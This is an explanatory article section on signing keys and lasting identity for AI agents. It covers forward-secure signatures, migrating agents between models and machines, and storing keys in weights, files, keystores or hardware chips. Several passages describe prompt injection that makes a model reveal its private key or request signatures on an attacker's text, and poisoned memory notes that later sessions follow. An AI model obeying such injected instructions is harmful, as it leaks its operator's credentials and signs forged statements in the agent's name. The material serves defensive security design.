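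### Protecting old signatures

Someone who steals a private key can backdate forgeries, so after a theft readers may doubt genuine old statements too. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, proposed forward-secure signatures in 1997 to address this, extending an idea Adam Back had suggested for encryption (Anderson 2002, *Two Remarks on Public Key Cryptology*). The public key stays the same for years, but the signer regularly uses an irreversible computation to derive a new private key from the current one, then erases the current one.

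Anderson's version starts with a list of secret numbers and erases one or more of them after each signature. Bellare and Miner (1999), in *A forward-secure digital signature scheme*, developed a scheme with fixed time periods. They proved it secure assuming that factoring is hard and treating the hash function's outputs as random. Krawczyk (2001), in *Simple Forward-Secure Signatures From Any Signature Scheme*, showed how to get the same protection from ordinary signature schemes.

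In a simplified version, the signer picks a random seed for the first month and computes two different hashes from it. One becomes that month's private key and the other becomes the next month's seed. Repeating this gives keys for 120 months. The signer puts the 120 public keys in a hash tree, publishes the root as the permanent public key, and erases every secret except the first seed. At the end of each month, the signer computes the next seed and erases the old one. Each signature comes with that month's public key and the seven hashes that link it to the root. A thief who steals the March seed can compute the keys for March and every later month, but not for February.

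The signer could instead publish a new public key every month. But readers would then need to find each one in a public, trusted place, which *Forward-Secure Signatures with an Unbounded Number of Time Periods* (2002) describes as difficult to maintain.

Forward-secure signatures do not protect statements made after a theft, since the thief can compute all the later keys. Anderson thought his method mainly provided "backward" security, under the definitions that others had begun to use. Protecting earlier statements depends on the signer erasing each old secret, which readers can't check. A forgotten January backup would let a thief forge signatures from January onwards, and a dishonest signer could keep old seeds to backdate statements.

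### Logging key changes

A public log of key changes, like the certificate logs that Chrome and Safari require, makes it hard for a thief to replace a key secretly. The author, or a program, checks the log every day, and any entry the author didn't make reveals the theft. If the author also logs every statement, readers can reject statements that are missing from the log. But someone has to keep checking the log, and it makes the author's signing activity public.

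A log also can't establish which of two key holders is the author. If the old key signs its replacement and only the first entry counts, a thief who acts quickly can lock the author out. With pre-rotation, the thief can't make a valid entry without the next key.

### A theft in March, noticed in June

The following example shows which signatures survive under each remedy:

- 5 January: the author publishes key A.
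- 10 February: the author signs a forecast.
- 14 March: a thief copies A's private key.
- 20 April: the author, unaware of the theft, signs a correction to the forecast.
- 2 May: the thief signs a false statement.
- 9 June: the author discovers the theft and responds.
- 15 July: the thief signs another false statement and dates it 3 February.

The February forecast remains valid in every case. The table applies to a verifier who believes the date written in a statement unless the remedy provides a better date.

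| Remedy used alone | Author's April correction | Thief's May statement | Thief's backdated statement | Who can name the next key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old key signs new key | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Author and thief |
| Revocation on 9 June | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Nobody |
| Pre-rotation on 9 June | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Author |
| Two of three trustees approve a replacement | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Trustees |
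| Forward-secure monthly keys | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected | Author and thief |
| Public log of statements and key changes | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected | Whoever logs a change first |
| Every signature needs two of the author's three keys | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected | Author |

Only the last remedy distinguishes the April correction from the May forgery, because under the others the same private key is enough to make both. It works because the thief has just one of the three keys, but the author needs two devices to sign anything.

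With the other remedies, the author could ask readers to reject everything signed after 14 March. The May forgery would then fail, but so would the April correction, which the author would have to sign again with a new key. Readers would also have only the author's word for the date of the theft. KERI similarly allows a replacement to override ordinary entries made with the stolen key. In Smith's design, the log splits into a main branch and a disputed one, so the rejected entries remain visible. The author may still be answerable for a disputed entry, depending partly on how many witnesses had signed it.

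An author working alone could combine pre-rotation with a public log of statements. The backdated forgery would then fail, the thief couldn't name a successor key, and an author who watched the log would discover the theft by 2 May.

### Selling and sharing keys

These methods all depend on the author wanting to keep control. An author who wants to sell an identity can give the buyer a copy of the private key, along with the next key if there is one, and signatures made before and after the sale will look the same. In case the seller has kept a copy, a careful buyer will ask the seller to sign a change to a key that the buyer has generated. The change may appear in a public log, but it looks the same as a routine replacement by the same person.

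Such an identity can be valuable to sellers on dark net markets, which are anonymous sites used mostly to trade drugs. Sellers can't use their legal names, so they depend on good reviews, but the sites often close without warning. A seller who moves to another site may find their username already taken, but can still show the same PGP key. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (2021), a study of the markets Agora and Evolution, used the public keys that sellers had to provide to match their accounts across sites.

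Booij and colleagues used the same method on a larger scale. They extracted 21,544 different keys from archived pages of dark net markets between 2011 and 2015, and matched 2,925 of them to usernames and customer reviews, which they used to estimate sales. They treated the activity under each key as one career. One key, created on 25 December 2013, connected four usernames on four markets.

About 2% of these careers, 50 in all, accounted for at least 31% of the revenue, or some $50.8 million. They lasted 526 days on average. Another 507 careers lasted about as long but earned roughly a fifth as much each. The remaining 80% or so lasted four months on average, and their sellers sold very little. Booij and colleagues also cite earlier research on sellers who joined the forum of another market, Dream, after police shut down AlphaBay and Hansa. It found that about 60% of them kept their previous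 identity, and two thirds of those kept exactly the same username and key.

The study measured how long sellers' keys were in use, which may differ from how long each person was in business. Booij and colleagues acknowledge that several people might share a key and that one person might use several. The data would show a single career if a seller sold the business together with its key, but two if a seller started again with a new key. Copying another seller's public key would be of little use, because the copier couldn't read customers' encrypted orders. A partner, or someone who bought the business, could read them with the private key. The study did not measure how often sellers transferred their keys to someone else.

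A customer may not care that a key has changed owners if the goods still arrive, but it matters much more to someone who wants to know who wrote an old forecast, or whether the person who made a promise is still the one answering for it. Asking the holder to sign a new challenge can't reveal a sale, and asking about old private letters may not either, since the seller can hand over the letters with the key.

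### Commitments that last for decades

Even a key that nobody steals or sells will stop being good evidence once a quantum computer can break it. A new signature from the block 9 key, for example, would then no longer be a reason to think the signer is Satoshi.

NIST plans to remove vulnerable schemes from its standards by 2035 and expects high-risk systems to change much earlier. The timetable comes from *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), which NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page still listed as a draft in the summer of 2026. In a NIST presentation in March 2026, Regenscheid summarised the proposal as deprecating the schemes after 2030, which means discouraging but still allowing them, and banning them after 2035.

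The dates vary with the strength of the key. In the draft's table, as reproduced in PQC Countdown's *NIST's Roadmap*, the 2030 date applies to weaker versions of RSA and of ECDSA, another elliptic-curve scheme. EdDSA, the family that includes Ed25519, has only the 2035 date. According to the consultancy Encryption Consulting, the US government has already told federal agencies in a memorandum to follow the draft and finish migrating by 2035. These are administrative deadlines, and a quantum computer that can break Ed25519 could arrive before or after them.

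To keep an old commitment alive, an author can sign it again with a scheme that resists quantum computers:

1. Generate a key pair under a post-quantum scheme such as ML-DSA, which NIST has standardised.
2. List the hashes of all the old statements and their signatures, together with the old and new public keys.
3. Sign the list with both private keys.
4. Put the list in a dated record whose security depends on hashes, such as a newspaper or a widely copied log.

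An attacker who later breaks the old key can forge any signature under it, but can't add the forgery to a list that strangers already hold. The author has to distribute the list before anyone can break the old key, because afterwards an attacker could make an equally convincing one. If the author has lost the old private key, anyone can still record the old statements and signatures before the key is broken. This preserves evidence that the old key signed them, but doesn't establish a new key.

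Post-quantum signatures take up more space. Regenscheid gives 1,312 bytes for a public key and 2,420 bytes for a signature in the smallest version of ML-DSA, each roughly forty times the size of its Ed25519 counterpart. An author can avoid most of this extra space by using Ed25519 for ordinary statements and publishing a 32-byte hash of an ML-DSA key as the next key. If a quantum computer arrived unexpectedly, an attacker could forge statements with the Ed25519 key but couldn't choose the next key. The author could then publish the ML-DSA key and continue under the same identity.

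## Deciding what an AI system's key should name

Readers cannot tell whether a new key continues an AI agent's identity unless they know what that identity is. Since the agent's first statement, its operator may have replaced the model, moved the software to another machine or started a second copy, and researchers disagree about which of these changes produces a different agent. The key's publisher can prevent much of this confusion by stating at the start what the key identifies.

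### Five candidates

A key could name a model's weights, one instance, or a persistent agent with its stored memory. It could also name a deployment, meaning a model that an operator has configured and offers as a service, or the operator itself. In *AI Identity*, a survey of about 80 sources, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) similarly distinguish the trained model, the configured agent, the running process, and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated. They warn that confusing these leads to mismatched solutions.

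The table shows whether each kind of identity survives three common events. Its last column assumes that nobody has stolen the key.

| The key stands for | Session ends | Operator replaces the model | Software moves to another machine | Holders at once | What a valid new signature supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Survives | Ends | Survives | Anyone who has been given the key | A holder vouches that this model made the statement |
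| One instance | Ends | Ends | Usually ends | One | The same run made this statement and the earlier one |
| Persistent agent | Survives | Survives | Survives | One by rule, more if someone copies the files | The agent with this stored history made the statement, or its operator did |
| Deployment | Survives | Depends on the operator's published terms | Survives | Possibly thousands of instances | Some instance of this service made the statement |
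| Operator | Survives | Survives | Survives | Every person and program the operator authorises | The operator stands behind the statement |

A hash identifies weights better than a key does, since changing a single weight changes the hash. But a hash can't be used to answer a challenge, and because the private key is stored outside the weights, a signature shows only that whoever holds the key took part. Readers need separate proof that the named model was running. Otsuka and colleagues add that two deployments of the same weights have the same identity at the level of the weights, even if they behave differently.

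An instance key suits a long negotiation, where the other side wants to know that the instance signing the contract is the one that agreed to the price an hour earlier. The harness can delete the key when the run ends. With a deployment key, a customer can hold the service to a promise that one instance made, but the next instance may have no record of it.

An operator key matters most when money or legal liability is at stake. An AI agent has no legal personhood, as Otsuka and colleagues note, so a court would look for a person or company to hold liable. But the operator's signature does not show whether an AI system or an employee wrote the text.

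Suppose the agent from the earlier example publishes its forecast in session 1. The operator replaces its model after session 15 and moves it to a new server after session 30, and the agent claims the forecast in session 40. If the key stands for an instance, nobody can honestly make the claim, because the instance that made the forecast is gone. If it stands for the weights, the claim is false, because a different model made the forecast. If it stands for the persistent agent, the claim is true. If it stands for the operator, the claim is also true but is weaker evidence of the agent's skill, since the operator may run a hundred other forecasters.

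An operator that hasn't defined the agent in advance can choose a definition after seeing the result, claiming a correct forecast as the agent's own or dismissing a wrong one as the work of an old model. The original signed statement should therefore name the operator, say what the key stands for, list the events that end the identity, and say whether copies may use the key. For example: "This key stands for the forecasting agent run by Example Ltd. The agent continues through changes of model and machine, which Example Ltd will log. Any second copy will have its own key." Readers can't enforce these terms, but they can cite them if the operator later departs from them.

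Many organisations have not yet had to decide what an agent's key should name, because they do not give agents separate identities. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% do. The others run agents on shared keys (45.6%) or on people's credentials, so a record of what an agent did may not show which agent did it, or even that an agent was involved.

### An agent made of identity, memory and code

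Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, make a detailed case for the persistent agent. They define it as "the continuity-bearing substrate of identity, memory, and executable body", and write the agent at time t as P(t) = (I, M, B):

- I is the identity record, which includes the agent's name, relationships and values.
- M is its private memory, including unfinished work.
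- B is its "body", meaning its code, prompts, tools and policies, with a version number.

The model, harness and host machine run the agent, and chat accounts and other channels connect it to people. By definition, an operator can replace any of these without creating a new agent. Zhao and Zhao don't claim that a new model will behave like the old one, and they make no claim about consciousness or personhood.

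I, M and B can change over time, but every change must be traceable. When an operator only moves an agent, I and B must keep the same versions, and the new M must be a traceable continuation of the old one. Memory can therefore grow during a move, but it can't be reset without detection. New code or a new identity record requires a separate, authorised step.

Zhao and Zhao then distinguish several operations that people often lump together, including these four:

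- In a restart, the operator starts the process again in the same environment. It is the same agent.
- In a migration, the operator replaces the model, harness, machine or channel. It is the same agent once the new system has passed its checks.
- In a replication, someone runs the same saved state more than once at the same time. The copies share a history, but no copy is the sole continuation unless someone coordinates them.
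- In a fork, someone creates an agent under separate control. It has a new identity and its own private memory.

You can't tell from a name or serial number whether an agent has been migrated or replicated. If someone copies the agent's directory to two servers, both copies contain the same identifier, along with the private key if the harness stored it there. Zhao and Zhao therefore require a system to have the authority to continue the agent, as well as an identity record and a traceable history. Only one copy may hold that authority unless the agent's custodians have agreed rules for running several.

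Their migration procedure transfers this authority in six phases:

1. Quiesce and fence. The old system stops taking new work and raises a counter called the authority epoch. Cooperating programs reject anything that arrives with an older number.
2. Checkpoint. The old system saves the identity record, memory and unfinished tasks, and notes the code version. It can leave out passwords and keys and record only where to find them.
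3. Validate. The software checks the formats, hashes and history, and whether the new system can do what the agent's tasks need.
4. Bind. The new system connects to its own model, accounts and credentials.
5. Rehydrate. It loads the saved state and opens fresh sessions.
6. Verify and resume. It runs its checks, takes the next epoch number and continues the same tasks.

The old system must stay blocked after this, even if it comes back online. If the move fails, the operator can unblock the old system only after confirming that the new one isn't active.

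### Tests of migration

Zhao and Zhao built this design into an open-source agent called Enoch and tested it in three ways. They first moved an agent with existing memories and a work history from a laptop to a desktop and back while it ran on OpenAI's Codex. They then replaced Codex and the model GPT-5.6 Sol with Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Opus 5, and finally replaced Slack with Telegram. The hashes of the identity record and memory, the code version and the identifiers of 22 past tasks stayed the same throughout. The agent had no unfinished work to carry across.

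The second test covered unfinished work. A model on a laptop tidied four records and saved the result. The desktop checked the saved file, resumed the task and added up the totals correctly. The laptop copy refused to restart.

The third test sent agents on round trips from Codex to another AI system, Muse, and back. Each agent had an identity record, three numbers and a marker in its memory. Codex recalled the identity and marker and calculated a subtotal. Muse multiplied the subtotal and added a second marker. After the return, Codex had to recall both markers and the final result. After one qualifying run, Zhao and Zhao carried out five round trips, all of which succeeded at the first attempt. Each passed 28 checks on whether the agent's state had survived and 18 on whether the records were complete and free of unplanned repairs. Five controls, which did the same calculations under Codex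 on one machine without migrating, also succeeded.

In one more trip, Zhao and Zhao killed the Muse process before it replied. The agent resumed from its saved state and finished the task once, and the software rejected a reply to the abandoned request. Across these trips and the qualifying run, all 14 systems that had handed over an agent refused to keep running it.

The results show that the procedure can work, but they are little evidence of how often it will. A system that succeeds 55% of the time would pass five trials in a row about once in twenty attempts. Zhao and Zhao don't estimate a success rate, and they exclude an earlier pilot in which an operator had to step in. The tasks were simple arithmetic. An operator also passed the messages to Muse through a single ongoing conversation, so Muse's correct answers about an agent's identity are weak evidence that it had loaded the right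 memory. Nobody independently confirmed which models produced the answers.

The design also depends on outside services checking Enoch's epoch numbers, which Slack and Telegram, for example, don't do. Zhao and Zhao accept that their guarantee doesn't cover a detached or malicious copy with its own working credentials. To stop such a copy, someone would have to revoke its credentials, or an outside service would have to reject it.

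If the old laptop still has the agent's private key, readers will accept signatures from it no matter how many times the epoch number has gone up. An operator can reduce the problem by changing keys at every migration. The new machine would start using the next key under pre-rotation, and readers would reject new statements signed with the old key. This works only if the next key was never on the old machine.

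### A lasting entry in a register

*SoulAuth* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an identity service, which is software that other systems use to find out who is contacting them. It represents the continuing identity of each person or long-running AI system with a permanent entry called an ActorIdentity. Accounts, keys, login sessions, client programs and running processes have separate entries with their own lifetimes, and replacing one of them doesn't create a new actor.

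Their reason is that these things have different roles. An actor uses a key to prove who it is, and a client is the program it connects through. If a service treats the key as the actor, an actor that replaces a stolen key appears to be a stranger. If it treats the client as the actor, two agents that use the same program appear to be one. Wang and colleagues consider the central security failure to be a successful login that the service attributes to the wrong actor.

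The permanent entry must keep identifying the same actor after a key change or a process restart, and later changes must not alter who gets credit for past events. If a log stores only a username and looks up the owner when someone reads the log, reassigning the username also gives the new owner credit for everything the previous owner did. Wang and colleagues therefore want each event to stay attached to the actor that the service recorded at the time.

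This establishes the continuity of an account holder in a register, but not of a mind. Wang and colleagues leave aside whether AI systems are conscious or legal persons. Their definition requires an AI actor to "remain recognizable as the same subject after legitimate changes" to its keys, sessions, clients or running processes, but doesn't mention memory. If an operator erased everything an agent had stored but kept its entry, the agent could still count as the same actor under SoulAuth, while Zhao and Zhao would see a break in its history.

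The register also depends on whoever runs it, since someone has to decide which changes are legitimate. A reader who doesn't trust that organisation needs a copy of the key history that the organisation can't edit. Wang and colleagues found that their first release only partly meets their design. One gap is in linking past events to the permanent entry, the feature a reader would need most when checking an old claim.

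### One lasting identity or a new one for each task

Wang and colleagues want identities that last, as do Zhao and Zhao. Lasting identities let people use an agent's past to decide whether to trust it now, as customers on dark net markets did when they followed a seller's key from one site to the next. They also make it harder for an agent to escape a bad record by taking a new identity after every failure. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, describe a related danger, in which one person runs a swarm of cloned agents under separate identities to manipulate a market or get around a reputation system.

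A good record can mislead, however, if the agent has changed since earning it. Ramil and colleagues warn that an operator could build a reputation with one model and then secretly replace it with a malicious one. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports a similar concern from the Kantara Initiative, an industry group that works on digital identity. Kantara calls it "identity drift" when an agent's abilities change but other systems keep trusting it as before. It also sees risks in identities that remain after an operator retires the agent and in unused credentials that attackers can exploit.

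The opposing view is that an agent should get a new identity for each job. The Coalition for Secure AI, another industry group, argues in *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) that older systems for managing access assume long-lived human accounts, whereas agents are "autonomous, short-lived, self-updating" and may act for many users at once. It proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to verifiable facts, such as a signature on its current code and model. Other systems would check the identity and these facts whenever the agent did something critical.

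Short key lifetimes limit the damage from theft. If a thief copies a key at a random moment and nobody notices, a key valid for a year stays useful to the thief for six months on average, and one valid for ten minutes for five minutes. Theft is a real risk because people often leave agents' credentials unprotected in configuration files and logs, as NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* points out. Many of these credentials are bearer tokens, secret strings that work for anyone who presents them. A signing key is safer in one respect, since the agent never has to send it to anyone.

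Giving an agent a new identity can also help with poisoned memory, but only if the new identity starts with an empty memory. Suppose an agent reads a web page containing a false instruction and saves the instruction in its notes. Every later session that loads the notes may follow it, and the agent will sign the results with a genuine key. Starting each task with an empty memory prevents this, whether or not the key changes. If an operator issues a new key every ten minutes but keeps loading the same notes, the agent may still follow the false instruction and sign the results with each new key.

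An operator can combine a lasting identity with short-lived keys:

1. The operator publishes a lasting public key for the agent and keeps the private key away from the machine that runs it.
2. At the start of a task, the harness generates a temporary key pair. The lasting key signs a certificate stating that the temporary key may sign for this agent, for this task, between 14:00 and 14:30.
3. The agent signs its work with the temporary key, and the harness then deletes the private half.
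4. A verifier checks the lasting key's signature on the certificate and the temporary key's signature on the work. The verifier also confirms that the work appeared in a dated record before 14:30.

The dated record guards against backdated forgeries. The agent must keep the certificate for as long as it may want to claim the work. The certificate issuer becomes the best target for a thief. If the issuer approves every request from the harness, an attacker who controls the harness can obtain as many valid temporary keys as they like.

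So most of the conflict is about whether the temporary keys should be tied to a lasting identity. Wang and colleagues don't think every program needs a permanent identity. A process that handles a single request may not need one if the application that started it is responsible for the result. An agent that will still be accountable for a forecast five years later needs one, even if it uses a different key every day.

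### The state of the standards

NIST has not settled the question either. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) asked the public whether the information that identifies an agent should be fixed or depend on the task, and whether its identity should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisations. NIST received about 650 emailed responses, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said standards are normally much more mature when this kind of work begins. More respondents wanted to adapt existing standards than to start again.

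NIST's August post calls for a combination in which agents have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the identity of the user or system operating them. It also calls for short-lived agents to have short-lived credentials. On 27 October, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should be an accountable identity that others can trace to whoever launched it, with minimal, temporary and revocable access. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle, and it plans to publish a practice guide with worked examples. Both NIST posts are voluntary guidance.

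The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, also hosts proposals about agents. Anyone can submit a proposal as an Internet-Draft, which is not a standard and expires after six months unless renewed. Otsuka and colleagues discuss one individual draft, AIMS, which combines existing standards and explicitly covers how to manage an agent's lifecycle but leaves important security sections unfinished. Another, *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), proposes tying each agent's identity to a physical security chip or smart card.

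Otsuka and colleagues rate only one of the technologies they examined as ready for production. SPIFFE, together with related IETF work called WIMSE, issues short-lived credentials to running programs. It can show that a trusted process is making a request, but it "authenticates the container and not the content", so it doesn't show what the process will do next.

### Where the definitions conflict

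Booth and colleagues define agents as systems capable of "autonomous decision-making and taking action with limited human supervision". This definition helps to decide whether something is an agent, but not whether it is the same agent as last year. The definitions that do cover identity over time are incompatible with each other.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether an agent remains the same when its model is replaced. When Zhao and Zhao replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with Claude Opus 5, they counted the result as the same agent. Ramil and colleagues want an agent's identity to include a hash of its model, along with its behaviour, its keys and the human responsible for it. They treat an undeclared change of model as tampering, so their scheme would raise an alarm if an operator made the same replacement without registering it. The Coalition for Secure AI would expect the agent to present new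 evidence about its model after the replacement. Otsuka and colleagues treat an agent as a "configured deployment" with a system prompt, a persona and permission to use certain tools, and they give the model a separate identity.

Moving to another machine causes a similar conflict. Zhao and Zhao treat the machine as replaceable, but the registry draft relies on physical hardware because "no software can fake" it. An operator could move a smart card to a new computer, but not a chip built into the old one. An agent whose identity depended on such a chip couldn't keep its identity when it moved from a laptop to a desktop without a further rule linking the two chips.

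Proposals also disagree on whether someone must be responsible for an agent. NIST wants to tie each agent to the user or system operating it, and Ramil and colleagues require a responsible human. But the registry draft also covers agents that "may not have a responsible human operator". Someone seeking compensation for a broken promise would get little help from the identity of an agent with no responsible human.

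Even the word "instance" has several meanings. Otsuka and colleagues use it for a running process, which may last for seconds. Zhao and Zhao use it for an installed agent that keeps its identity when its model or machine changes. The registry draft refers to "the specific hardware instance" that runs an application. An operator who promises one key per instance could therefore mean a key that lasts for a single conversation, for the life of a computer, or for as long as somebody keeps the agent's files.

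## Keeping the private key: who can make the AI's signature

An operator who promises an agent one lasting key also has to choose where to keep the private half. A language model retains nothing between sessions, so the private key must be in its weights, in text that the harness feeds it, or in separate software or hardware that signs for it. A verifier needs to know who can read the key and who can get texts signed with it. Anyone who reads the key can copy it and sign from anywhere until verifiers stop accepting it, while someone who can only submit texts for signing can do so only as long as they have access to the machine.

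The table compares four places to keep the private key. Its last column assumes the verifier has reliable information about where the key is, because a signature from a key in a text file looks the same as one from a key in a secure chip.

| Where the key is | Who can read it | Who can cause a signature | What a verifier may infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, anyone with the weights, and anyone who extracts the key by questioning the model | The same people | Somebody who has had access to the model signed |
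| Context or memory file | The operator, often the company hosting the model, and anyone who steals the file | The same people, and anyone who can trick the model | Somebody who has seen the file, or tricked the model, signed |
| Keystore | The keystore's administrator | The administrator, the operator, the harness, and any intruder who can send requests | Somebody with access to the keystore asked for this signature |
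| Hardware module | Nobody, unless the module has a flaw | Anyone who controls the computer it serves | This module signed for whoever controlled it |

### In the weights

A developer could store a private key in a model's weights by training the model until it can recite the key. Every instance would then share the key, and so would everyone with a copy of the weights, including anyone who downloaded them if the developer released the model. Keeping the weights secret may not protect the key, since researchers have repeatedly got language models to output passages from their training data. Replacing the key would mean training the model again.

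The model would also have trouble using the key. An Ed25519 signature requires several hashes and exact arithmetic on numbers of about 77 digits. A model that worked through this in text would write the key, or numbers that reveal it, into a record that the operator can read. If it passed the key to a signing tool instead, the harness would have access to it.

### In the context or a memory file

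It is much easier for the harness to save the key in a file and load it into the context at the start of each session. This gives a persistent agent a key that other instances of the same model don't have. But the operator can read the file. If the operator rents the model from another company, the harness also sends the key to that company's servers with the rest of the context.

An outsider can get the key through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email. The attacker might tell the model to paste its key into a form. An operator can instruct the model never to reveal the key, but this works only if the model always follows the operator over the attacker. Leaving the key out of the context isn't enough either if the model has a tool that can open the file where the key is stored.

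A thief may be able to steal an AI agent's private key without tricking the model. In February 2026 the security company Hudson Rock reported that malware had stolen the files of one person's OpenClaw agent, an AI assistant that runs on its user's own computer. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealer Targets OpenClaw to Loot Victim’s Digital Life*, the stolen files included an access token, both halves of the key pair that the device used for signing, the agent's memory files, and a file called soul.md, which set out the agent's principles and limits.

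According to Cybersecurity Help's *Infostealer malware targets OpenClaw AI agent files in first documented attack*, the malware was collecting files that matched certain terms and picked up the agent's files without specifically targeting them. Hudson Rock, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), predicts that malware developers will probably write modules specifically for AI agents.

A thief could use the token to connect from outside only if the victim's computer accepted outside connections, but could use the private key to sign as the victim's device from anywhere. The thief also had the agent's identity record and memory, which are most of what Zhao and Zhao count as the agent itself. If a verifier suspected theft and asked about the agent's private history, the thief might therefore answer correctly.

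### A leak of 1.5 million tokens

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, lost control of its agents' credentials in a different way. Its agents logged in with bearer tokens, secrets that the site had to be able to recognise, and it stored them in its database. On 31 January 2026 the cloud security company Wiz told Moltbook that anyone on the internet could read the tokens. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that 1.5 million were exposed. An attacker with an agent's token could post and send messages as that agent.

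The database was exposed because Moltbook's developers had not set rules on which rows each visitor could read or change. The website's code contained a key to the database, which is normal for the database service Moltbook used, provided that developers also set those rules. The site blocked access to the tokens less than two hours after Wiz's first message, but anyone could still edit posts for another 75 minutes, as Wiz showed by changing one. The database also held 4,060 private conversations between agents, and in some of them agents had sent each other passwords for outside services.

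Signatures would have limited the damage. If each agent had signed its posts, Moltbook would have needed to store only public keys, which a thief can't use to sign posts. An edited post would also have failed verification. But an intruder who could change posts could probably have changed the stored public keys as well, so readers would have needed copies of the keys from a source outside Moltbook.

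### In a keystore

A keystore is a program that holds the private key, accepts a text and returns a signature. The model's context contains the text and the signature but never the key, so an attacker can't use prompt injection to make the model reveal the key.

The keystore still signs whatever an authorised program sends. Suppose the forecasting agent's model outputs "70% chance of rain in Leeds tomorrow" and a request for a signature. The model only produces text; the harness reads it, sends the forecast to the keystore and publishes the signed result. An operator who prefers 90% can change the number before it reaches the keystore, or write a ten-line script that sends forecasts to the keystore without running a model. In both cases the keystore receives a normal request and produces a valid signature.

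The signature doesn't show that the model chose the words, or even that a model was running. To show that a model was running, the operator would need separate evidence about the program that requested the signature, such as an attestation, which is a report of what code is running, signed by the hardware. Even proof that the model produced the sentence wouldn't show that it chose the words, since the operator could have told it to repeat them exactly.

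Prompt injection also remains a danger. A malicious web page can't extract the key, but it can contain instructions for the model to request a signature on a sentence the attacker wrote. If the model complies, the harness and keystore work as designed and sign the attacker's sentence with the agent's genuine key.

An intruder who gets into the harness for an hour could have the keystore sign 36,000 statements at ten a second, date some of them next year, and publish them then. Verifiers can defeat this by requiring each signature to cover a fresh challenge or, for public statements, a recent unpredictable value. A more serious danger is that the keystore might sign a message naming the intruder's key as the agent's next one, so the operator should keep the key that approves replacements somewhere else.

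An operator can limit what the keystore signs. For example, the keystore might accept only forecasts in a fixed format, sign at most ten a day, and log every text. Readers can rely on these limits more if an independent company runs the keystore, because the operator then can't read the key, raise the daily limit or delete log entries. Readers also have better reason to believe that no one else has a copy of the key. But the operator still decides which forecasts to send, and the keystore company could sign forecasts of its own.

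### In a hardware module

A hardware module generates the key internally and has no command for exporting it. Most recent PCs have one, called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), either as a separate chip or as part of the processor. Smart cards and some USB security keys work similarly. Malware like the program that robbed the OpenClaw user could not copy the private key from such a device. But in 2017 researchers found a fault in chips made by Infineon that made it feasible to compute some private keys from the public ones.

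Like a keystore, a module signs whatever its computer sends. Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, acknowledges that malware on that computer may be able to use the protected key and act as the same agent. The malware can do this only while it stays on the computer, so the owner can stop it by cleaning or disconnecting the machine. The owner is also likely to notice the theft of a card or USB key because the device is gone, whereas copying a key file leaves the original in place.

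Some security keys sign only when someone touches them. An agent that works unattended can't use one to sign everyday statements, but an operator could use one for rare decisions, such as approving a replacement. The touch shows that a person was there, but not that they read the text, and most of these devices have no screen to display it.

### One identity for each device

Drake, who runs a company that registers agents, wants hardware modules to make identities scarce as well as protect keys. Software can create a key pair in a fraction of a second, so one person can invent thousands of agents and have them vote, write reviews or vouch for each other. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, and Moltbook had no defence against it. Wiz found that anyone could register millions of agents with a simple program, and that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million agents, an average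 of 88 each.

In the April 2026 version of the draft, Drake argues that nobody can extract, clone or transfer the unique key that a manufacturer puts in each secure chip. The registry accepts each chip for only one identity, so someone who wants a thousand fake agents must buy a thousand devices. Drake said this would make large-scale identity fraud "economically infeasible".

The October version sets out how a registrar, a company that enrols agents, would check a TPM:

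1. The registrar checks the manufacturer's certificate for the chip's built-in key.
2. It encrypts a random value so that only that chip can recover it, and the chip uses the value to authenticate its replies.
3. The chip creates a separate key for signing, and its replies prove that both keys are in the same chip.
4. The registrar hashes the built-in public key. The central registry refuses the enrolment if that hash already belongs to another identity.

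The registry never frees the hash for reuse, even if the agent's owner retires it. This strengthens Drake's case, because a fraudster who ruins one identity can't enrol the same chip again under a new name.

Drake has had to close some gaps in the "one device, one identity" rule. The May version let a device have a separate identity in each of several registries. It also accepted either of two kinds of built-in key, and many chips have both. The October version allows one registry and one kind of key. Drake has tried the new TPM check on only four chips, and his company's service doesn't use it yet.

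Even if the rule works perfectly, it sets a price for fake identities, and some attackers will pay it. Suppose a suitable security key costs $50. Keys for Moltbook's 1.5 million agents would have cost $75 million in total, but the average owner, with 88 agents, would have paid $4,400. A thousand fake reviewers would cost $50,000, which is too much for a prank but affordable for someone manipulating a market. An attacker who already controls thousands of infected PCs might be able to enrol their chips without buying anything.

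An honest company running 300 agents on one server would also have to buy hardware. The server has a single TPM, so the company would need 299 cards or security keys to give every agent an identity at the highest levels. In the October abstract, Drake no longer calls large-scale fraud infeasible. He says that an identity must cost something to get and its holder must answer for how it is used, but that the number of identities per device needn't be fixed.

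### A device is not an agent

An agent may move to another computer, but the chip stays in the old one. Drake therefore keeps the agent's permanent identifier separate from its devices. When the agent moves from a laptop to a desktop, the laptop's key signs an approval, the desktop's chip goes through enrolment, and the registry disables the laptop's key and adds the desktop's in one step. The identifier stays the same, but all later signatures come from the new key. Drake doesn't let the public look up devices' keys in the registry, so for strangers to check a five-year-old forecast, the agent would have to publish its old keys and the links between them itself.

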